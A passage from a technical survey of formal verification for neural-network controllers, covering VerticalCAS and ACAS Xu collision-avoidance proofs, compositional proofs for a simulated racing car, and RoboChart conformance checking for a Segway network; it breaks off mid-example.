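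From a state in $A_{10}$, the ownship keeps its distance for ten seconds whatever the pilot does. From a state in $E_{10}$, it does so for at least one series of the pilot's choices. In the competition's results for −22.5, the proof for the middle acceleration gives a series of choices that works from every starting altitude, so the starting states are all in $E_{10}$. The refutation for the worst acceleration shows that they are not all in $A_{10}$.

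A guarantee that some choice of permitted acceleration keeps the aircraft clear is weak, because the pilot doesn't know which choice is right. A failure is more informative, because it means no pilot who follows the advisories can stay clear.

A specification can also mix the two kinds of statement, for example to express how long a pilot can respond weakly and still recover. In the run above, after one second at $g/4$, the pilot can still switch to $g/3$ and stay at least 101 feet above the intruder, provided the advisory remains the same. After two seconds at $g/4$, even switching to $g/3$ leaves the aircraft only 99.1 feet above the intruder. An ordinary reachable set can't express this difference because it merges the results of all choices. A bad state in the set shows that some choice leads there, but not whether another choice would have avoided it.

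VenMAS translates the networks, the pilot's choices and the negation of the property into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable records whether a ReLU neuron is on. Any solution to the program is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

Checking that "some choice avoids the intruder" can require a much larger program than checking that "every choice avoids the intruder". A single bad run disproves the "every choice" property, so its program grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Disproving the "some choice" property requires a starting state from which all runs are bad. The program then needs a separate copy of the calculation for each branch, and the number of branches can triple with every step.

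These properties must specify a fixed number of steps. A fixed number of steps involves finitely many neurons and choices, so an algorithm can in principle check every combination. Without a limit, no algorithm can answer every question of this kind, even if the pilot has no choice.

As with hybrid automata with a stopwatch, the reason is that such a system can imitate a computer, in this case a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. One real number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position and another stores the tape to the right, with one decimal digit per symbol. ReLU networks can do the arithmetic needed to change these symbols. For example, if one side is 0.121, multiplying by 10 and subtracting the leading 1 gives 0.21, which removes the nearest symbol. Adding 2 and dividing by 10 then gives 0.221, which puts a 2 in its place.

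### A proof for unlimited time, and a slow pilot

Julian and Kochenderfer nevertheless found a proof that holds for unlimited time for their original VerticalCAS networks. They divided the altitudes, climb rates and times into 653,600 cells. They then used the verifier ReluVal to determine which advisories each network could issue somewhere in each cell, which took 5.5 hours of processor time, and assumed that any of these advisories could occur anywhere in the cell. This replaced the networks with a finite table of possible advisories that somewhat over-approximates their behavior.

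The analysis started from every cell with 40 seconds left and followed every cell the aircraft could reach. It also allowed intruders to appear later from far above or below. When the time ran out, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later, which proves safety for all time, including encounters where the aircraft stay together horizontally.

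This proof assumed an acceleration of 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb or descent advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened the permitted range in both directions. The proof still succeeded with a margin of 5 ft/s² but failed with a margin of 6 ft/s². At the 5 ft/s² margin, the smallest distance at $\tau=0$ was 101 feet.

The range from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s² includes the weak climb from the two-step example, but this does not contradict the competition's refutations, because the 2019 proof requires 100 feet of vertical distance only once the aircraft have no horizontal separation. Its networks are also slightly larger, with 25 neurons per layer instead of 20.

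A pilot who reacts late is a more serious problem. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled a delay of up to three seconds by letting the pilot follow any recent advisory, and the analysis then found that many near mid-air collisions were reachable. For example, suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the ownship has passed above the intruder, the system switches to advising a climb. The pilot may by then be following the advisory to descend, and the cycle can repeat.

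Each advisory in this example is reasonable for the state in which the system issues it. All nine networks could satisfy the property "if the intruder is slightly above, do not advise a climb", and the aircraft could still come too close, because properties of the separate networks don't cover the pilot's delay or the order of the advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer repaired the system without changing any network. They added a rule that blocks a second reversal, which requires the system to remember how often it has reversed, and the proof then succeeded again.

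### Forward and backward through ACAS Xu

Most work on verifying aircraft networks has used a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The prototype advises either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Two earlier studies analysed it in a closed loop, both assuming an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

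Clavière and colleagues computed forward from the start of an encounter. They placed both aircraft at the same altitude, which leaves five networks, and fixed the speeds at 700 feet per second for the ownship and 600 for the intruder. The intruder enters a circle of radius 8,000 feet and must never come within 500 feet of the ownship.

They divided the possible positions and headings of the intruder into 198,764 cells. Because the last advisory determines which network comes next, they kept a separate set of states for each advisory and merged sets only if they had the same advisory. When the proof for a cell failed, they split the cell into eight parts and tried again, at most twice.

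After about 12 days of computing, Clavière and colleagues proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states over a 20-second horizon, including the motion between samples, and left 9.7% undecided. The proved share was lowest, around 75%, for intruders approaching from the front left or front right. They suggest that an aircraft could use this map in flight and switch to a more robust controller when it meets a starting state without a proof.

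Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from the near-collisions and let the speeds vary. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small sets, each with a last advisory.
2. Compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate, this calculation is exact.
3. Try each of the five advisories that could have come before, since each one selects a different network. Keep only the states where that network really issues the advisory in question.
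4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves safety, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter can begin.

To make the third step feasible, they changed the controller so that it rounds the state to a grid before the network runs. The states in each small set then round to only a few grid points, so running the network once at each point is enough. The method therefore works for networks of any size or type.

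With a coarse grid, the full range of speeds gave 1,267,200 sets of near-collision states. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the same starting states also led to collisions when the original networks were used without rounding. In one encounter, the ownship was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the path. In another, the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, so the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and a near-collision followed within seconds.

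Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, the fastest ownship in any near-collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near-collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. They then proved the rounding controller safe, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a case at 964 feet per second in which the original networks led to a collision.

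The proof has two gaps that do not affect the collisions. It applies to the original networks only if the aircraft also rounds their inputs, and it checks the distance only once per second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, an intruder can cross the 1,000-foot-wide near-collision zone in half a second, between two checks.

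## A racing car: proofs joined along the modes of a hybrid automaton

In VerticalCAS, the automaton's modes record the last advisory. For a car on a race track, the modes can instead be parts of the task, such as going straight or turning right. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) uses such modes to prove that a simulated car completes any track made of five kinds of segment, in any number and order. Each computed proof covers only a few seconds of driving.

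### The car and its sensor

The car is a model of the F1/10, a racing car at one tenth of full size. Its state consists of a position $(x,y)$, a heading $\theta$ and a speed $v$:

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\frac{v}{0.45}\tan\varphi,\qquad \dot v=1.633\,(2.4-v).$$

A network sets the steering angle $\varphi$ every 0.1 seconds. The throttle is constant, so the speed approaches 2.4 m/s.

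The network receives 21 readings from a LiDAR instead of the state. A LiDAR is a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of its laser beams. The beams spread out to 115 degrees on either side and reach 5 metres. A full scan has 1,081 beams. If a wall is $d$ metres away and a beam meets it at an angle $\beta$ from the perpendicular, the reading is $d/\cos\beta$.

This formula makes verification difficult when a beam runs almost parallel to a wall. With the wall 0.75 metres away, the reading is 4.32 metres at 80 degrees and 4.79 metres at 81 degrees, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading becomes almost half a metre of uncertainty in the input. A beam may also hit either of two walls, depending on the car's exact position. The verifier then has to follow both cases as separate branches, as it did with the quadrotor's commands.

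### Five modes and eight networks

The five segments are a straight, 90-degree turns to the left and right, and 120-degree turns to the left and right, all 1.5 metres wide. Each segment is a mode. The differential equations are the same in every mode, but the walls and sensor readings differ. Because the track ahead is unknown, the automaton can switch to any of the five modes at the end of a segment, so one automaton describes every track that can be built from these segments. At each switch, a reset re-expresses the car's position and heading relative to the new segment, without moving the car.

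Ivanov and colleagues trained two steering networks by reinforcement learning, one for each right turn. For left turns, the car mirrors the readings and reverses the steering command, and on straights it uses the 90-degree network. Both networks have two hidden layers of tanh neurons. (The main text gives 64 neurons per layer and an appendix gives 32.)

The car also uses a mode predictor, made of six smaller networks, to determine from its readings which steering network to use. Five are exit detectors, one for each mode. The predicted mode stays the same until its exit detector signals that the car has left the segment, and the sixth network then selects a new mode.

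The predictor can choose the wrong mode at the start of a sharp turn, because the corner is out of the sensor's range and the readings look like those of a straight. In simulation, it sometimes made this mistake far from a turn and corrected it as the car came closer.

The proof covers the complete controller with all eight networks, so it must show that the car stays safe even while a wrong prediction makes it use the wrong steering network. As in VerticalCAS, the remembered mode is, strictly speaking, part of the state, so a proof about a segment has to allow for every mode the controller could remember when the car enters that segment.

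### The proof rule

Each mode $q$ gets an entry set $\text{In}_q$ and an exit set $\text{Out}_q$. The proof rule has three conditions:

1. Every starting state lies in the entry set of its mode.
2. From every state in $\text{In}_q$, the car stays safe and reaches the end of the segment in finite time, at a state in $\text{Out}_q$.
3. Whenever the automaton can switch from $q$ to $q'$, the reset turns every state in $\text{Out}_q$ into a state in $\text{In}_{q'}$.

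If all three hold, the car never hits a wall and keeps completing segments forever. The approach follows Hoare logic, a classical method for proving a program correct piece by piece, with a precondition and a postcondition for each piece.

A rectangular track, which alternates between a straight and a right turn, shows why this works. Suppose that only the car's distance from the middle of the lane matters, and that a tool has proved the following (the numbers are invented):

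| Segment | Car enters within | Car leaves within |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 cm of the middle | 4 cm |
| Right turn | 5 cm of the middle | 8 cm |

A car that enters the straight within 10 centimetres of the middle leaves it within 4, which is close enough for the turn. It leaves the turn within 8 centimetres, which is close enough for the next straight. The same two proofs then apply again, so they cover any number of laps. If the tool could only show that the car leaves the turn within 12 centimetres, the argument would fail, because the proof for the straight doesn't cover a car that enters 11 centimetres off centre.

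With these numbers, two right turns in a row are not allowed, since 8 centimetres is too far out to enter a turn. To allow segments in any order, every exit set has to fit into every entry set. With five modes, this takes 25 comparisons. Together with the proofs for the five modes, these comparisons cover all 9,765,625 sequences of ten segments and every longer sequence.

### Finding sets that fit together

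Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* that a car driven by separately trained networks can finish one segment close to a wall and facing it, which makes the next segment hard to drive. In the 2021 work, a hand-designed reward keeps the car near the middle of the lane after most turns. The 2023 method instead trains the networks against an adversary that picks the next segment. This can produce better controllers for unknown tracks, but it does not prove them safe.

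To find the entry and exit sets, Ivanov and colleagues start with small boxes and simulate runs from random states inside them. If a run from an entry box ends outside the exit box, an algorithm enlarges the exit box to include the end point. Larger exit boxes can require larger entry boxes. The attempt fails if an entry box would have to include a state from which the car crashed. Simulation yields only candidate boxes, so a verifier must still prove condition 2 for them. Ivanov and colleagues changed the reward and repeated the whole procedure three or four times before a proof succeeded.

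The algorithm found the same entry set for all five modes. In this set, the car is between 75 and 83 centimetres from the left wall and points straight ahead to within a quarter of a degree. The controller can detect a new segment up to one control period (0.1 seconds) late, by which time the car may be up to 24 centimetres into it. The car is already at its full speed of 2.4 m/s, so the guarantee doesn't cover a car that starts from rest.

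### What the proofs cost

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig for the proofs within each mode, with entry sets slightly larger than those the algorithm had found. They divided the entry set for each turn into 1,000 cells, each 5 millimetres square.

| Proof | Cells | Hours per cell | Of which for the networks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 5.80 | 0.31 | 5,800 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 7.08 | 0.35 | 7,080 |
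| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.22 | 0.58 | 12,220 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 11.41 | 0.53 | 11,410 |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 19 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The straight has two proofs because its length can vary. The first shows that the car settles into a narrow range of positions and headings, and the second shows that it keeps returning to this range as it moves forward.

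The total is about 36,500 hours, which is more than four years on one processor core, or at least 19 days on the 80-core machine that Ivanov and colleagues used. The networks accounted for only about 5% of that time. The late switch greatly increased the total. Without the extra 24 centimetres, each turn needed 20 cells, and all four turns took about 210 hours.

The LiDAR added even more to the verification time. Ivanov and colleagues also verified a version in which the controller receives its true position and heading and always knows the mode. That proof took about four hours in total, even though the entry set was 30 centimetres wide. This version also used smaller networks, and the results for left turns followed from those for right turns by symmetry.

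Verisig proves that the car can start anywhere in a segment's entry set and will reach the exit set without a crash. For a turn, the proof covers roughly 13 metres, or five seconds of driving. The modes extend this guarantee to any number of segments in any order, which requires only comparisons between boxes and no further analysis of the networks. Another tool could replace Verisig, but the modes do not help if a single segment is too hard to verify.

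### Comparison with following the whole track

Ivanov and colleagues argue that following the car around a whole track would not scale, because approximation errors accumulate, but they do not report a timed comparison. The nearest evidence is in *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), which followed the same car model through one right turn for 7 seconds, starting from a line 20 centimetres wide and using one network with no mode predictor. With 21 beams, the successful proofs took between 42 and 115 processor hours per network. With 41 beams, the computations for two of the 100 pieces of the starting line did not finish within a day, and with 61 beams there was no proof.

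For one known turn, the direct computation therefore takes much less time than the 5,800 hours in the table, even allowing for the simpler controller and smaller starting set. The joined proofs are worth the extra time on long or unknown tracks. Each proof starts again from small cells, so the excess from one segment does not carry over into the next. A direct computation would have to carry this excess forward or divide its sets again after every turn, and it would need a new proof for each new track.

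Dividing the task also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues tried using a single network for one of their example tracks, but none of the networks they trained, which had up to 256 neurons per layer, completed a lap.

### What the model leaves out

In the 2021 model, the sensor has no noise, the walls are perfectly straight, every segment has exactly the specified shape, and there are no other obstacles. The model also computes the sensor readings from the current segment alone, which is correct only if the next corner stays out of range until the car has entered the next segment. The 90-degree turn barely meets this condition, because its inner corner is 5 metres from the start of the segment, right at the limit of the sensor's range.

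The 2021 controller drove only in simulation, but Ivanov and colleagues tested their twelve 2019 networks with 21 beams on a real car. Each network drove ten runs in a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. When a beam bounces off a reflective surface, the sensor reports that there is no obstacle in that direction. Grouping their results by whether Verisig had found a proof gives these numbers of safe runs:

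| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. The counts do not support this as a comparison between networks, because those without a proof drove safely about as often as those with one (90% against 91%). Proofs were usually missing only because the tool had run out of time. With the surfaces uncovered, the training method mattered far more than the proof. Networks trained with the TD3 algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with an older algorithm, DDPG, in 22 of 60. The two DDPG networks with proofs were safe in only 2 of their 20 combined runs.

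Simulations with five missing beams near the turn reproduced much of this behaviour, so the faults can be modelled. None of the algorithms that Ivanov and colleagues tried produced a network that withstands them. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses similar faults, with three or five missing beams or added noise, to study safety monitoring on a square track with four right turns.

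### Adding sensor errors to the proof

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) include measured sensor errors in the verification. Their car has the same equations of motion, but a larger network and a filter estimate its heading and its distance from a reference path. Verisig receives only a bound on the estimation error, obtained from recorded runs, and does not analyse this network.

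In its basic form, the statistical method, conformal prediction, starts with the largest error from each of 99 recorded runs, sorted from smallest to largest. There is at least a 95% probability that the largest error in a new run of the same kind is no greater than the 95th number. Geng and colleagues refine this by using separate bounds for different regions of the track, since most of the error occurs near the corner. They also limit the number of branches by grouping similar reachable sets and enclosing each group in a single set, which saves time but includes some states outside the original sets.

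Their racing-car study covers one turn, and joining several such results would not be straightforward. The 95% guarantee applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution as in the recorded runs, whereas condition 2 of the proof rule covers every state in the entry set. A car leaving a turn generally has a different distribution of positions from the recorded starts. Even if the 95% held for each new segment, the guarantee for twenty segments would fall to about 36%.

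Other researchers have built probabilities into the proof rule. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), each learned part of a controller has entry conditions, exit conditions, a time limit and a minimum probability of success. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, apply a related idea to the racing car. They place the car on a grid, with eight possible headings, and measure how often its perception network gets each state wrong in each kind of segment. Unlike the 2021 work, theirs assumes the car always has the correct segment type.

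Their entry condition is a set of probability distributions over the car's states. Suppose that, from any distribution in this set, every kind of segment has a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and that the runs without a failure end with a distribution in the same set. Then $k$ segments in any order have a failure probability of at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

Watson and colleagues found a condition with $\varepsilon=0$ for straights alone, so in the model the car can drive any number of straights without failure. For straights and right turns they obtained $\varepsilon=0.13$, which bounds the failure probability at 75% after ten segments. Including left turns raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.74, and the bound is 93% after two segments.

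These bounds are loose. For a car that almost certainly starts in the middle and points straight ahead, a direct calculation gives a failure probability of at most 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. Watson and colleagues also caution that the numbers come from a coarse model. A tighter value of $\varepsilon$ would make the bound grow more slowly, but for any value above zero the bound still approaches 100% as the track gets longer. The 2021 proofs hold however long the car drives because they rule out failure in every segment, which they can do only by assuming a perfect sensor.

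## A Segway robot: the network as a function inside a model of the software

Attala and colleagues ask whether a robot's control software still works as designed after a network replaces one of its parts. Answering this requires only a model of the software, so they leave out the equations of motion and the sensor model that the proofs about the racing car needed. Their example is a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that falls over unless its motors keep correcting its tilt.

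### The software as communicating components

They describe the software in RoboChart, a diagram language from the University of York. According to Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), robot programmers often drew state machines without a precisely defined meaning and discussed timing in ordinary prose. RoboChart gives such diagrams a mathematical meaning. A model has a robotic platform, which lists what the hardware can sense and do, and one or more controllers, usually defined by state machines. These parts communicate through events, which can carry values. RoboChart's companion program, RoboTool, translates the diagrams into a form that verification tools accept. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses this translation to automatically produce evidence for safety arguments.

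*Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) describes the Segway's software. The platform reports the tilt, the gyroscope readings and the speeds of both wheels. Three small controllers turn these readings into corrections for tilt, forward speed and rotation. A central state machine adds up the corrections and sets the two motors. It gets a new tilt correction in every cycle and the other two less often. If the tilt exceeds a limit, the state machine stops the motors, because the robot can no longer recover.

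The tilt controller computes

$$u = P\,e + D\,d,$$

where $e$ is the tilt error, $d$ is a gyroscope reading that serves as its rate of change, and $P$ and $D$ are constants. The network replaces this controller.

In the original model, the central state machine called the three controllers as subroutines. Attala turned them into components that run in parallel and exchange events, and reports that the new model is equivalent to the old one. A network component with the same two inputs and one output can then replace the tilt controller without a change to any state machine. RoboStar, the York group that developed RoboChart, has published the version with the network online.

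The model contains state machines but no hybrid automaton. None of its variables follows a differential equation, and the sensor readings can take any values.

### Traces, refusals and refinement

RoboChart gets its mathematical meaning from CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation Tony Hoare introduced in 1978. A CSP process is a pattern of events. When two processes run in parallel, they must perform any shared event together, and one can pass a value to the other through that event.

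A trace is the sequence of events that a process has performed so far. A refusal is a set of events that the process will not perform at that point, however long its surroundings offer them. One cycle of the tilt controller looks like this:

| Events so far | Event that the controller may not refuse |
|---|---|
| none | input of $e$ |
| $e$ | input of $d$ |
| $e$, $d$ | output of $Pe+Dd$ |
| $e$, $d$, output | none (the cycle is over and the next one begins) |

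Traces alone are not enough to specify a controller. Suppose a faulty controller accepts $e$ and $d$ and then stops, refusing to give an output. All its traces are also traces of the correct controller, so comparing traces would not reveal the fault. But the Segway's central state machine sets the motors only after the tilt correction has arrived, so it would wait forever.

A process $Q$ refines a specification $S$, written $S\sqsubseteq Q$, if $S$ allows every trace and every refusal of $Q$, and $Q$ diverges only where $S$ does. A process diverges when it gets caught in an endless series of internal events. $Q$ can be more definite than $S$. For example, if $S$ allows either 3 or 4 as the output for some input, $Q$ can always output 3 for that input.

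### The network as parallel processes

Attala and colleagues model every neuron as a process. For each incoming connection, a small process receives a value and multiplies it by the weight. Another process collects the products, adds the offset, applies ReLU and sends the result to the next layer. The neurons of a layer run in parallel, and so do the layers.

The Segway's network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. Attala lists its weights and offsets, which give

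$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(1.22838\,e+0.132874\,d+0.125424),\qquad u=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.744636\,h-0.107753).$$

The inputs range from 0 to 1. If both are 0.5, the hidden neuron's two products are 0.614 and 0.066, and it sends 0.806 to the output neuron. The output neuron's product is 0.600, and its output is 0.492. One cycle therefore has seven messages: two inputs, three products, the hidden neuron's result and the output.

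Only the two inputs and the output should be visible to the rest of the software. CSP's hiding operator does this by making selected events internal. Hiding can make a process unpredictable. Suppose a process lets its environment choose between events $a$ and $b$, and sends 1 after $a$ and 2 after $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are hidden, the environment can no longer choose between them, and whether the process will send 1 or 2 can't be predicted from outside.

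The network offers no such choice. Its neurons may finish in a different order each time, but every neuron waits for all its inputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. After hiding, what remains is a process that accepts $e$ and $d$ and answers with $f(e,d)$, where $f$ is the usual composition of layers. (The connection process in the 2023 paper has a wrong index, so that a neuron would read the same value over every connection. The later versions have the right one.)

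*Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2024) derives the absence of deadlock and divergence from the one-way flow of data through the network. Attala also used the model checker FDR to confirm that the process is deterministic, and that a version which computes one neuron after another gives the same results. FDR explores every state of a finite model and cannot handle real numbers, so these checks used rounded values and a selection of network sizes. The checks support the general argument but do not prove it for every network.

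On a computer, the order of additions slightly affects the sum, because each addition rounds its result. Attala ran implementations in Java, C++ and Python on 30,000 inputs and found differences of at most one millionth.

The formula for this network simplifies further. With inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden neuron is always on, so

$$f(e,d)=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9147\,e+0.0989\,d-0.0144).$$

Except in a small corner near zero, the network is itself a linear controller with a small offset.

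### Conformance with a tolerance

Even a good network will not reproduce $Pe+Dd$ exactly, so it cannot refine the tilt controller. Attala and colleagues therefore loosen the specification before they compare. In the 2025 paper, a network process $N$ conforms to a controller $S$ with tolerance $\varepsilon$ on a set $C$ of channels if

$$\mathrm{Approx}_{\varepsilon,C}(S)\ \sqsubseteq\ N.$$

The process on the left behaves like $S$, except that a value it sends on a channel in $C$ may differ by up to $\varepsilon$. For the Segway, $C$ contains only the output channel. If the controller would send 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.085, the network may send any value from 0.415 to 0.585. The network must send an output after it has received both inputs, and not before.

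If a detailed design $Q$ refines an abstract design $S$ in the ordinary sense, and the network conforms to $Q$ with tolerance $\varepsilon$, then the network also conforms to $S$ with the same tolerance. Engineers can therefore rework the software until it contains a replaceable controller, as Attala did with the Segway, and then replace that controller with the network.

The tolerances of two successive conformance steps add up. If one network stays within 0.085 of the controller and a second stays within 0.085 of the first, the second may be up to 0.17 away from the controller. Attala concludes that conformance is not suitable for comparing networks with each other.

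### From two processes to one inequality

In the theory that Attala and colleagues use in Isabelle, a contract describes one cycle of a process. It covers the conditions under which the process does not diverge, the traces and refusals while it waits, and the complete trace at the end. The contracts of the tilt controller and the network have the same shape once hiding has removed the internal messages. They differ only in how the output depends on the inputs. Attala and colleagues prove that conformance therefore follows from an inequality about the function alone:

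$$|f(e,d)-(Pe+Dd)|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all } e,d \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

The general theorem covers any number of inputs and outputs and includes the scaling of their ranges. If the specification allows several outputs for the same input, the theorem requires the network's output to be close to all of them. This condition is stricter than conformance, so a network can conform and still fail it.

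This inequality is a component-level property, so Marabou, a specialised tool, can handle the numerical reasoning while Isabelle handles the events. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the tool began as a new implementation of Reluplex, an earlier procedure for ReLU networks. Given a network and a description of a violation, Marabou either finds an input that produces the violation or reports that none exists. In a comparison by Attala and colleagues, it proved their chosen properties twice as fast as 13 other tools.

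They divide the range of each input into 100 intervals, which splits the square of possible inputs into small cells. Within each cell, they compare the network's output with fixed numbers, the controller's outputs at corners of the cell, instead of giving Marabou the original inequality. The method works for any controller, linear or not, whose output rises with its inputs. When Marabou finds a violation, it returns the input that caused it, which can be used in the next round of training.

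With a small safety term $\delta=10^{-6}$, they report a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.085$ for the Segway's network. The network's tilt correction, on a scale from 0 to 1, may therefore be off by up to 8.5% of the full range.

RoboTool generates the process model of the network and translates it for Isabelle, but the step from there to contracts was still partly manual in 2025. Isabelle does not recheck Marabou's results, so the combined proof depends on Marabou being correct. Marabou can produce certificates for its results, and Attala and colleagues suggest that Isabelle could check them in future. Alternatively, Brucker and Stell's work on networks in Isabelle could replace Marabou.

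### Which corner of the cell

Whether the test proves the inequality depends on the choice of corners, and Attala and colleagues printed three versions of that choice. Let $S_{\min}$ be the controller's output at the corner of a cell where both inputs are smallest, and $S_{\max}$ its output at the corner where both are largest. If $P$ and $D$ are positive, the controller's output everywhere in the cell lies between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$.

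| Version | The network's output must lie between | Largest deviation this permits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper | $S_{\min}-\varepsilon$ and $S_{\max}+\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon+(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$ |
| Lemma in Attala's thesis | $S_{\min}-\varepsilon$ and $S_{\min}+\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ upward, $\varepsilon+(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$ downward |
| 2025 paper | $S_{\max}-\varepsilon-\delta$ and $S_{\min}+\varepsilon+\delta$ | $\varepsilon+\delta$ |

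A controller with one input, whose output equals that input, is enough to check this. Suppose the cell runs from 0.4 to 0.5, the tolerance is 0.05, and the network outputs 0.54 for the input 0.41, an error of 0.13. The 2023 condition permits outputs up to $0.5+0.05=0.55$, so the network passes. Under the 2025 condition the limit is about $0.4+0.05=0.45$, so the network fails. The controller's output is at least 0.4 everywhere in the cell, so a network output below 0.45 can't exceed it by more than 0.05.

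The thesis shows that the mistake came in at a step labelled "propositional logic". Before that step, the derivation compares the network with $Pe+Dd$ at the actual inputs. The step replaces those inputs with the corners of the cell, which changes the meaning. The derivation also ends with the condition from the 2023 paper instead of the one in the lemma.

The 2025 condition is sound but stricter than necessary. In the example, even a perfect network fails, because it outputs 0.5 for the input 0.5. The cells have to be narrow compared with the tolerance. With cells of width 0.01, every network that stays within 0.04 of the controller passes.

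The difference between the versions is small for the Segway. The cells are 0.01 wide in both directions and, judging from the network's slopes, $P$ and $D$ add up to about 1 on this scale, so the controller's output varies by about 0.01 within a cell. Under the 2023 condition, a tolerance of 0.085 would therefore have guaranteed a deviation of at most about 0.095.

The term $\delta$ is there because Marabou accepts "at least" constraints but not "more than" constraints. As printed, $\delta$ slightly weakens the test, so the proved bound is, strictly speaking, 0.085001. Searching for deviations of at least $\varepsilon$ would have worked without $\delta$.

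The number of queries matters more, because the tolerance of 0.085 holds for the whole range only if the queries covered every pair of intervals. Two inputs with 100 intervals each make 10,000 pairs, and the 2023 paper requires one condition for each pair. The 2025 paper describes one query per interval, and its formula for the Segway uses the same interval for the error and the difference. Taken literally, the formula covers only the 100 pairs in which the two inputs are nearly equal, though this is probably a slip in the notation.

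For a network this small, the exact deviation can be computed without cells. The network has two linear pieces on the square, one where the output is zero and one where it is not. On each piece, the difference from a linear controller is largest at a corner, so evaluating it at all six corners gives the exact deviation. These are the four corners of the square and the points $(0.0157,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.145)$, where the boundary between the pieces meets the square's sides. For the invented constants $P=0.9$ and $D=0.1$, the deviation is about 0.015, while the test with 10,000 cells could not confirm any tolerance below about 0.025. Cells are useful for larger networks, which have too many pieces for this method.

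### What carries over to the motors

With conformance established, facts about the old software can carry over to the new. Attala and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that the original Segway software sets both motors to $P$ times the tilt if the tilt is within the limit, $P$ is not zero and all other constants of the three controllers are zero. They conclude that the same holds for the software with the network, up to a tolerance.

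The software only adds the tilt correction to the other two corrections, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in it changes each motor's speed by at most $\varepsilon$. Other software could react more strongly. If the central state machine stopped the motors whenever the correction exceeded 1, corrections of 0.99 and 1.01 would lead to different events, and no tolerance on values would cover the difference. The Segway's software decides whether to stop from the measured tilt, which the network does not affect. Attala notes that conformance of a part does not guarantee conformance of the whole, so each system needs its own check of how it uses the network's output.

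The property also assumes that $D$ is zero. The network has no constant $D$ to set to zero, and its output rises by about 0.1 when $d$ goes from 0 to 1, so it seems to imitate a controller with a nonzero $D$. Transferring the property as stated would require a network that conforms to the controller with $D=0$. For this network, the natural counterpart is that the tilt's contribution to each motor's speed stays within $\varepsilon$ of $Pe+Dd$.

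These guarantees have no time limit. The proof covers one cycle for every possible input, and the network keeps no state between cycles, so the same proof applies to every later cycle. None of the reachability tools in the earlier sections could get an unlimited time horizon so easily. The software model treats each pair of readings as a new, arbitrary input, so it has no reachable set that could grow.

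The network can replace only a controller that computes its outputs from its current inputs and stores nothing between runs. The tilt controller qualifies because it receives the tilt's rate of change as an input. Although it is named AnglePID in the model, it lacks the "I" of a PID controller, the integral term that adds up past errors. If the network replaced a controller with that term, another component would have to store the sum and pass it to the network, much as VerticalCAS stores its last advisory outside the networks.

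The guarantees concern the order of events but not how long they take. The RoboChart diagrams give the Segway a fixed cycle time and a time budget for each controller, but the contracts do not mention time. They show that the network always responds, but not that it does so before the next cycle is due.

### Balance needs a plant

None of this shows that the Segway stays upright. The original controller might have badly chosen constants, and a network that copies it faithfully would then let the robot fall too.

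Even if the original controller balances the robot, the effect of the tolerance depends on the plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tilt changes from $x$ to $1.5x-u$ in each step. The controller $u=x$ halves the tilt every time. A network whose output is always 0.085 too low gives

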